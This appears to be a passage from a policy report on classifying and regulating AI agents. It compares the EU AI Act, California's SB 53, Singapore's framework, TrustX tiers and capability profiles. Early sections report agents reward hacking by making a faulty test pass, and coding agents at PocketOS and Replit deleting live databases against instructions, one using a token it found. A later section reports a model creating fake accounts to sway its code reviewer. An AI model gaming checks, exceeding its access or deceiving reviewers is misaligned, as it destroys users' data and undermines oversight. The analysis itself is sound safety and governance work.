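In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered, controlled experiments to study how agents influence each other. The experiments involved 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work properly. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told the agents not to bypass tests or write code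 for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

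The work agents saw from their teammates had an even larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated.

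A level assigned to one agent does not describe a group. If 16 agents each cheat 7 percent of the time and never see each other's work, about one will cheat on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 percent. If the system accepts that first cheat and shows it to the whole team, and agents copy it 94 percent of the time, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next round. Averaged over all teams, that is at least 10 cheats per team instead of about one, even though each agent still has the same model, tools, instructions and level.

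Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The neighbors were likely the cause, given the experiments that changed only the shared record, but this comparison alone does not prove it.

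Cheating carried over to new work in some conditions but not others. In a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not. When a fresh agent continued from the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

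These agents had no human approver, but they had an explicit rule and modest access: five tools, a private copy of the files and at most 20 actions. Excess access was therefore not the cause. The sentence about acceptance was a problem with the instructions that a developer could fix, but the copying came from how the models responded to a situation that single-agent tests leave out. The results support both of Vaid's explanations, that an accepted cheat works as permission and that it shows agents how to cheat.

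The experiments have limits. Vaid used one OpenAI model for 14 of them, planted the first cheat in most, and studied only programming problems with a faulty test. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it followed the rule and reported the faulty test.

### A deleted database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked.

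The founder, Jer Crane, was working in a test environment when the agent ran into a problem with account credentials. Gizmochina reports that instead of asking what to do, the agent searched the company's code and found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume belonging to the live database. The cloud provider, Railway, let the same command wipe the backups, and the service was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore data.

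Most of the public record comes from Crane's account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, is an AI-generated summary and adds little independent evidence. The agent's written confession, which headlines quoted, is weak evidence about why it acted, because AISI's replays showed that a model's answers to questions can differ sharply from its behavior during a task.

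In an earlier, similar incident in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that the agent had been instructed not to proceed without human approval.

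Both agents had low permitted autonomy for the action that did the damage. Crane's agent was allowed to delete things only on request, and Lemkin's had to wait for approval. Their effective autonomy was much higher because the software let them run the command anyway. Assigning them a lower level on paper would not have changed the outcome, because their instructions already required a low level.

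The main cause of the PocketOS incident was the agent's excess access, since its instructions were clear. The agent could read a token that could delete live data, and one command could reach the backups as well. Generalization probably contributed, because the agent got around an unexpected obstacle in a way its user had not wanted. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the agent's training included similar situations.

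### What human approval would have stopped

If Cursor's software had blocked every destructive command until Crane approved it, and the request had clearly named the live database, he would almost certainly have refused, which would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin would almost certainly have refused a similar request. Autonomy levels are therefore still of some use in rules for agents, because a requirement for human approval can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. But ordinary software has to enforce the requirement, since the model may not follow an instruction to ask first.

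Approval would probably also have stopped the attack on the software project. AISI could have let its agents read web pages freely but required a person to approve anything they posted or sent to outsiders. Approvers would then have had few requests to read, and a malicious submission to a stranger's project would have stood out. In the end, the project's own approval rule stopped the attack. The project accepted outside code only after a maintainer had reviewed it, which protected it even though the maintainers did not know the agent's level of autonomy.

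A human reviewer would have helped less in Vaid's experiments. The AI reviewer already kept cheating code out of the finished product, as a human could have, and a third of the agents still cheated after seeing the rejected work. The timing of a warning mattered more. After an honest agent's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record had already marked it as accepted. An approver who looks only at final results would be too late to give the earlier, more useful warning.

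Human approval also depends on the agent describing its actions honestly. Suppose two agents at the same level each propose 10 harmful actions, and each action needs a person's approval. The person refuses nine from the agent that describes its actions accurately, but only five from the agent that gives plausible but false reasons. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to influence the person reviewing its code, and its reasoning contained excuses that might satisfy a monitor. The share of errors that people catch, which a level is supposed to describe, can therefore depend on how the model behaves.

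Other safeguards would have worked without human judgment. A network rule that blocked outgoing messages would have stopped AISI's agents from contacting the maintainer, whether or not they believed the maintainer was real. At PocketOS, a token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion even if Crane had approved every request without reading it.

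## Other categories for regulating foundation-model agents

Regulators and companies can also sort AI systems without starting from how a person and a machine divide the work. They can sort by what people use a system for, how capable the underlying model is, what an agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions, or a profile of several scores. At least one law or published framework already uses each of these approaches.

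### What a regulatory category needs

A regulatory category determines which duties apply to a system. A good one has five properties:

- Someone can determine it before the system goes into use.
- It tracks hazard, so that systems in a stricter class are more likely to do harm, or would do worse harm.
- It survives model updates. Either the class still fits after the developer retrains the model, or retraining triggers a new assessment.
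- It is hard to game, for example by rewording a manual.
- It is cheap to apply, because a small company cannot spend a year classifying a scheduling tool.

Zheng and colleagues had similar aims for ExxonMobil's internal scale. They wanted different reviewers to reach the same conclusion, the definitions to outlast changes in technology, and lawyers and risk managers to be able to use them. But their categories leave out the model's technical details, so a system's category cannot change when a new version behaves worse. A scale can therefore outlast updates and still track hazard only if each update triggers new tests.

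A company can determine a system's autonomy level early and with little effort. But the level is a poor measure of hazard, and companies can try to game it, as Uber did in San Francisco when it argued that its test cars were not autonomous.

### Sorting by use

The EU AI Act sorts most systems by their intended purpose. According to the European Commission, it bans a few practices, places duties on "high-risk" systems, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and sets no rules for the rest. Officials preparing the law estimated that about 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements.

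A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, make sure the system keeps logs and arrange for human oversight.

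These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, an amendment to *Article 113* of the Act postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2, 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to August 2, 2028.

Sorting by use works best for a product with a single purpose. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, clearly belongs under employment even before it is sold, and it still belongs there after retraining. An unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job whether people wrote the program's rules or it learned them from old hiring decisions.

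In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft, because it cannot change the system's purpose or the area where people use it. The ranking program is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter approves every decision. On an autonomy scale, the recruiter's approval would put the program at a lower level, even if the recruiter read the rankings carelessly.

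A general-purpose agent has no single use to classify. The same agent may plan a trip, repair a database and rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to classify such agents by what the provider has written about them. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, technical documents and advertising.

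Suppose the developer of an office agent excludes hiring in all of these. A manager at a chain of bakeries then pastes 80 applications into the agent and asks for the best five. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) points out that, under the draft, reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. The agent would stay outside the high-risk class even though it did the same task as the ranking program.

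The Act partly addresses this by giving a provider's duties to any business that puts a general-purpose system to a new, high-risk purpose. But the bakery chain has never seen the agent's training data and could not vouch for its quality. If the developer had kept hiring among the agent's stated uses, the whole agent would be high-risk, even when it was only formatting spreadsheets. The same software can therefore change class when its sales documents change, which makes the category easy to game.

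The draft closes a loophole that could let a company split hiring between an agent that extracts facts from applications and another that scores them, then argue that neither makes a hiring decision. Wilson Sonsini explains that the Commission would treat linked agents as one system if the output of each influences the decisions.

Harm can also come from uses outside the eight listed areas. PocketOS's coding agent, for example, was working on software for car rental companies. The list is a reasonable guide to where a wrong decision about a person would do serious damage, but a poor one for agents, because a routine task can become dangerous when an agent meets an obstacle and finds its own way around it.

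### Sorting by capability or computing power

The AI Act also classifies models themselves, regardless of which products use them. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if technical evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks, including those from the models' use in agents.

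A developer can estimate the number of operations, *C*, before training begins. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and is over it.

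A training-compute threshold is the easiest of the alternatives to apply, and one of the few that can be checked before the model exists. It also suits general-purpose agents, because nobody has to predict what customers will ask them to do. A developer cannot avoid the threshold by advertising the model differently, but could stop training just below it.

But the computing power used to train a model is only one of many things that affect its hazard. The model with 17 trillion tokens is in the same class whether it summarizes novels in a sealed test or makes payments for a bank. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 would very probably share a class, despite behaving very differently in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. The threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to get more capability from fewer operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary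 to keep up.

Designation allows for a fuller assessment, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Point (e), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers benchmarks and evaluations of a model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without more training, its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks", its level of autonomy, and the tools it can access. The Commission believes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

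No other provision in these laws puts adaptability and autonomy so close together, but the Annex gives no scale for either and no rule for combining them. It also treats adaptability as success at new tasks, which is a reason to expect that people will use a model widely but does not measure what the model does when it fails. For example, the agent at PocketOS adapted very well when it searched through unrelated files for a token, and that search was part of its failure.

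Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty part of the law instead of resolving it, by treating systemic risk as a flexible legal category with unclear limits. This flexibility is useful when models change every few months, but it leaves a developer below the threshold unsure how the Commission would weigh, for example, high autonomy against few tools.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The law places the most duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and describe their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially changed model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

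SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by how a model behaves. The risk is that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve expert help with certain weapons, a model evading the control of its developer or user, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The last case includes autonomy in the description of a harm, which is more informative than an autonomy level alone. The thresholds exclude much smaller harms, such as the loss of a small company's database.

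Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead of computing power. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework lists long-range autonomy only as a subject for research, without a threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

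These thresholds track hazard more closely than a count of operations does, since testers look for the ability that would do the damage, but it is harder to tell whether a model has reached one. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for weapons, though it had not established this. That was a sensible way to handle the doubt.

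The developer sets the capability threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Capability tests also don't show how a model will use its abilities. Two models might be equally good at breaking into computers, but only one might break into a stranger's computer when its assigned target proves difficult.

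### Sorting by access and consequence

Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched by the government in January 2026, starts from what an agent can access and what would happen if it made a mistake. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

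The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. A coding agent that can search and read every file without asking, but can't change any of them, has more autonomy than one that can edit files and browse the web but needs approval at each step. The second agent could still do more damage if its user approved a bad request.

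IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, lists factors that make an agent's mistakes more serious, including access to sensitive data, the ability to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to reverse. It puts autonomy on a separate list of factors that make mistakes more likely, along with complicated tasks and exposure to untrusted websites.

The automation company Dayos used this kind of sorting for an agent that answers its employees' IT requests. The company asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

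| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the employee; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

The agent therefore has three sets of permissions, and no single autonomy level would describe it. The sorting also still applies when the model changes, because a password reset is equally easy to undo whichever model performs it. IMDA nevertheless recommends a new review after a model update.

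The best argument for this category is that it can limit harm even when nobody knows how the agent generalizes. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything above it. If salaries come to $1 million and the ceiling is $1.05 million, the agent cannot pay out $5 million, even if it misunderstands its task. In the earlier formula for harm from untested situations, the ceiling limits *s*, the average harm from an uncaught failure, even if *q*, the chance of a failure, is unknown. The ceiling would not by itself stop the agent from paying the wrong people.

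Whether an action is reversible depends on where the agent works. Zheng and colleagues compare an agent that saves changes to a code archive with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. The same model could write the code in both cases, but a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file after a mistake, while an operator cannot undo a reaction that has already started.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent in time. IMDA recommends ways to take a faulty agent offline, and suggests that software refuse an action by default if no supervisor is available to approve it. A default refusal is much more useful against fast mistakes than a stop button. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a supervisor would have had to notice the problem, understand it and press the button within that time.

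Access is hard to classify when one tool can do almost anything. A tool that looks up train times can have only a few effects, but a shell, the text window through which programmers run commands, can start any program that the user's account permits. IMDA gives a similar warning about agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, which can do whatever a person at that computer could.

Lists of approved commands offer only partial protection. In an example from Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, a user has approved a command that downloads documentation. A later command begins the same way but also writes a file to the computer. CodeBuddy can flag the difference and ask for approval again, but only if it detects that the command is suspicious, and someone will eventually think of a harmful command that it misses.

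An agent may also have more access than its owner believes, as the one at PocketOS did. To classify an agent by access, a company has to find every password and connection the agent could reach. This takes a lot of work in a large company, and the results are out of date as soon as somebody adds a new password or connection.

### When one high score decides the tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sorts agents into tiers based on their access and the possible consequences of their actions. A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on each of 12 dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, system reach, "blast radius" (how many people a failure could affect), reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is placed in Tier 3, the highest, if it scores a 3 on any dimension or if its role is fully autonomous, meaning the user only observes. Controls for Tier 3 include outside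 validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

This rule exists because a system with a low average score can still pose a serious danger. In one of the framework's examples, a system that advises doctors or financial staff averages only 1.42 points because people make the final decisions. But it goes into Tier 3 because it handles regulated data, which scores 3.

The rule also puts more than 99 percent of possible score combinations in Tier 3, the top tier. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 3¹², or 531,441, combinations, and only 2¹², or 4,096, of them contain no 3. Only one combination, with a 1 on every dimension, leads to Tier 1. Real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations, but of the framework's seven examples, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none is in Tier 1.

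The advisory system therefore shares a tier with a driverless car, even though the adviser mainly needs protection for its data and the car needs tests on unusual roads. The 12 separate scores are more useful than the tier they produce, because a company that looked only at the tier would not know whether to start with data protection or road tests.

Scoring also leaves room for judgment. In the framework's example, a transaction agent executes purchases and payments but scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric describes as "read-only or advisory". A 3, described as full authority to execute transactions, fits better and would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The example also rates the agent's actions as fully reversible, whereas IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions. According to the framework, users may interpret its scores differently. A company could take advantage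 of this to avoid Tier 3.

None of the 12 dimensions measures how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations, so changing the agent's model could leave every score the same. The framework recommends a new assessment after significant changes, but that assessment would use the same 12 dimensions.

### Sorting by profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep several scores separate. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on four scales:

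- *Autonomy* is how far it can act without outside direction or control. The scale is an adaptation of the car industry's levels.
- *Efficacy* combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A simulated world counts least and the physical world most.
- *Goal complexity* runs from one direct goal to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order.
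- *Generality* runs from a single task to everything people can do with their minds.

Their ratings show what autonomy leaves out.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and a language model that can operate a browser have the same autonomy score, but their scores for efficacy, goal complexity and generality differ clearly. Each scale also suggests a different kind of duty. Higher autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and higher efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people want. A general agent may need rules that cover several industries.

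Generality is the closest of the four to generalization beyond training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general agents may behave unexpectedly in contexts nobody anticipated. But the scale counts the kinds of tasks an agent does well. Waymo's cars score only 2 because all they do is drive, and they still encountered closed freeway lanes they could not handle. An agent that scores 3 might handle unfamiliar situations better or much worse.

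The efficacy scale fits software agents badly. Its three types of environment are simulated ones, "mediated" ones where the agent can affect the world only through people, and physical ones with tangible objects. A live customer database is none of these, yet an agent can delete it without human help and do real, lasting damage. Claude's score of 3 is a compromise, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude as working mainly through people but also able to act directly through other software.

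A profile is also harder to turn into law than a single class. Four scales with six values each allow 1,296 profiles, and a legislature would have to specify which profiles trigger which duties. As with NIST's three scores for unmanned vehicles, two profiles often can't be ranked against each other. Waymo's car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and neither needs stricter rules overall than the other.

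Profiles can also change quickly. Adding memory or a new tool may raise several scores even if the model stays the same, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. They acknowledge that choosing and validating measures for the four scales will take considerable work. For now, a profile is probably more useful as an inspector's checklist than as a legal category.

### Five systems compared

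Five hypothetical systems show how much the choice of category matters:

- an airliner's autopilot that holds height and heading by written formulas while the pilots monitor it
- a Level 2 car that steers and controls its speed with a trained network while the driver watches the road
- a robotaxi with no driver
- a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its trained network finds a target, which it then attacks
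- a coding agent with shell access to a company's live systems, which contacts its user only when it is stuck or needs approval

The autonomy column uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it can cover all five systems. The robotaxi's profile is their rating of Waymo. The remaining entries come from applying the published criteria to the hypothetical systems, and another assessor might score some of them a point higher or lower.

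| System | Autonomy level | Use (EU AI Act) | Computing power (10²⁵ operations) | Access and consequence (TrustX) | Profile (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based autopilot | 2 | Probably not an AI system | Outside | Tier 3 | 2, 4, 1, 1 |
| Level 2 car | 2 | Possibly high-risk, as part of a product | Probably outside | Tier 3 | 2, 4, 2, 1 |
| Robotaxi | 4 | Possibly high-risk, as part of a product | Probably outside | Tier 3 | 4, 4, 4, 2 |
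| Loitering munition | 4 | Outside if purely military | Outside | Tier 3 | 4, 4, 2, 1 |
| Coding agent | 4 | Depends on the uses its provider excludes | Inside, if it runs on a leading model | Tier 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 |

Autonomy levels group an aircraft autopilot with a Level 2 car because a person supervises each, even though the autopilot's formulas are much easier to predict than the car's neural network. They also group a driverless taxi, an autonomous weapon and a coding agent, which have little in common except that nobody approves each step.

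Classifying systems by use separates the coding agent from the vehicles, but it groups the Level 2 car with the robotaxi even though only the Level 2 car has a driver to catch its mistakes. The Commission names autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI, though the Act leaves most of the detailed duties for cars to vehicle safety law. The Act also leaves out both the autopilot and the munition, for unrelated reasons. It leaves out the munition because it excludes purely military systems, so other rules, such as the Pentagon's directive in the United States, have to cover it.

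The autopilot probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs. An ordinary formula does not infer in this sense. Written rules make a difference only in this column. Even here, the definition includes expert systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules people have encoded, so it does not separate written from learned behavior.

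Sorting by computing power separates the coding agent from the four systems that could most directly kill someone. That is reasonable for a class meant only for general-purpose models, but it could not replace safety rules for vehicles or weapons. The TrustX tiers group all five systems together. They include the autopilot because a crash would be irreversible, even though its behavior is easy to predict.

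Only the profile gives each system a different result, but it would not reflect a change from learned behavior to written rules. If the munition's maker replaced the trained network with a stored list of radar signals, as in the Harpy, the weapon would be much easier to predict, yet all four scores could stay the same. The profile separates the autopilot from the Level 2 car by only one point on goal complexity, which does not measure how either system acquired its behavior.

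### Evidence about unfamiliar situations as a separate requirement

None of these categories covers how a system behaves under distribution shift. A regulator could ask for evidence of this separately and use the categories to decide how much evidence each system needs. Aviation's learning assurance already works roughly this way for narrow systems.

For an agent, the developer might have to:

- state which tasks, tools and surroundings the tests covered
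- report results on kinds of tasks that it had kept out of development, and on familiar tasks with something changed, such as a missing file or a misleading web page
- show what the agent does when it gets stuck, and whether it stops or looks for a way around
- repeat the tests after each change of model

Some of this testing is feasible. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in those conditions is no higher than about 1 percent. Testing 20 kinds of change would take 6,000 runs, and a developer that updated its model every month would need 72,000 a year. Software could carry out most of them. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, however, would take about 30,000 runs without a failure for each kind of change, or 600,000 for all 20. Even then, the results would cover only the 20 kinds of change that someone had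 thought to test.

The most serious objection is that nobody has an accepted test of this sort for general agents. IMDA acknowledges that evaluating agents will require new approaches. Existing tests work best on narrow questions. For example, the consultancy Knovel checked 28 combinations of seven user accounts and four subject areas to test whether a property company's agent leaked information between departments. No comparable set of checks exists for everything a user might ask a general agent to do.

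More open-ended tests can still reveal problems. Google and Singaporean government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the applications did not need. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes considered these details relevant or assumed that it had to enter everything it had received. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes persuaded an agent to visit a website the chatbot had chosen. The developers learned what to fix from these findings, but the findings do not establish a pass mark that a law could require.

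A requirement without a reliable test could do harm. Companies might produce long reports about easy cases, and customers might mistake those reports for proof of safety. Small developers would struggle most with the cost. Models may also behave better when inputs look like a test than they do in deployment.

The objection is strong against a law that makes every agent pass a general test of generalization before release, but much weaker against using the evidence to set permissions. A company could let its coding agent change live databases only after testing it on unfamiliar database problems. Until then, the agent would work on a copy. Agents without such evidence would get narrower access instead of being banned, and their developers would have a reason to produce better tests. European aviation regulators already do something similar when they refuse learned components in the most critical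 roles.

Evidence can also come from a gradual release. GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds the government's digital services, first gave coding agents only to its own staff. It kept the agents away from critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central monitoring and a controlled way to connect to approved tools, and then began extending access to other agencies. Real work reveals problems that testers would not have thought of, and the early restrictions mean these problems can do little damage. But an agent's good record without outside tools is weak evidence of how it will behave with them.
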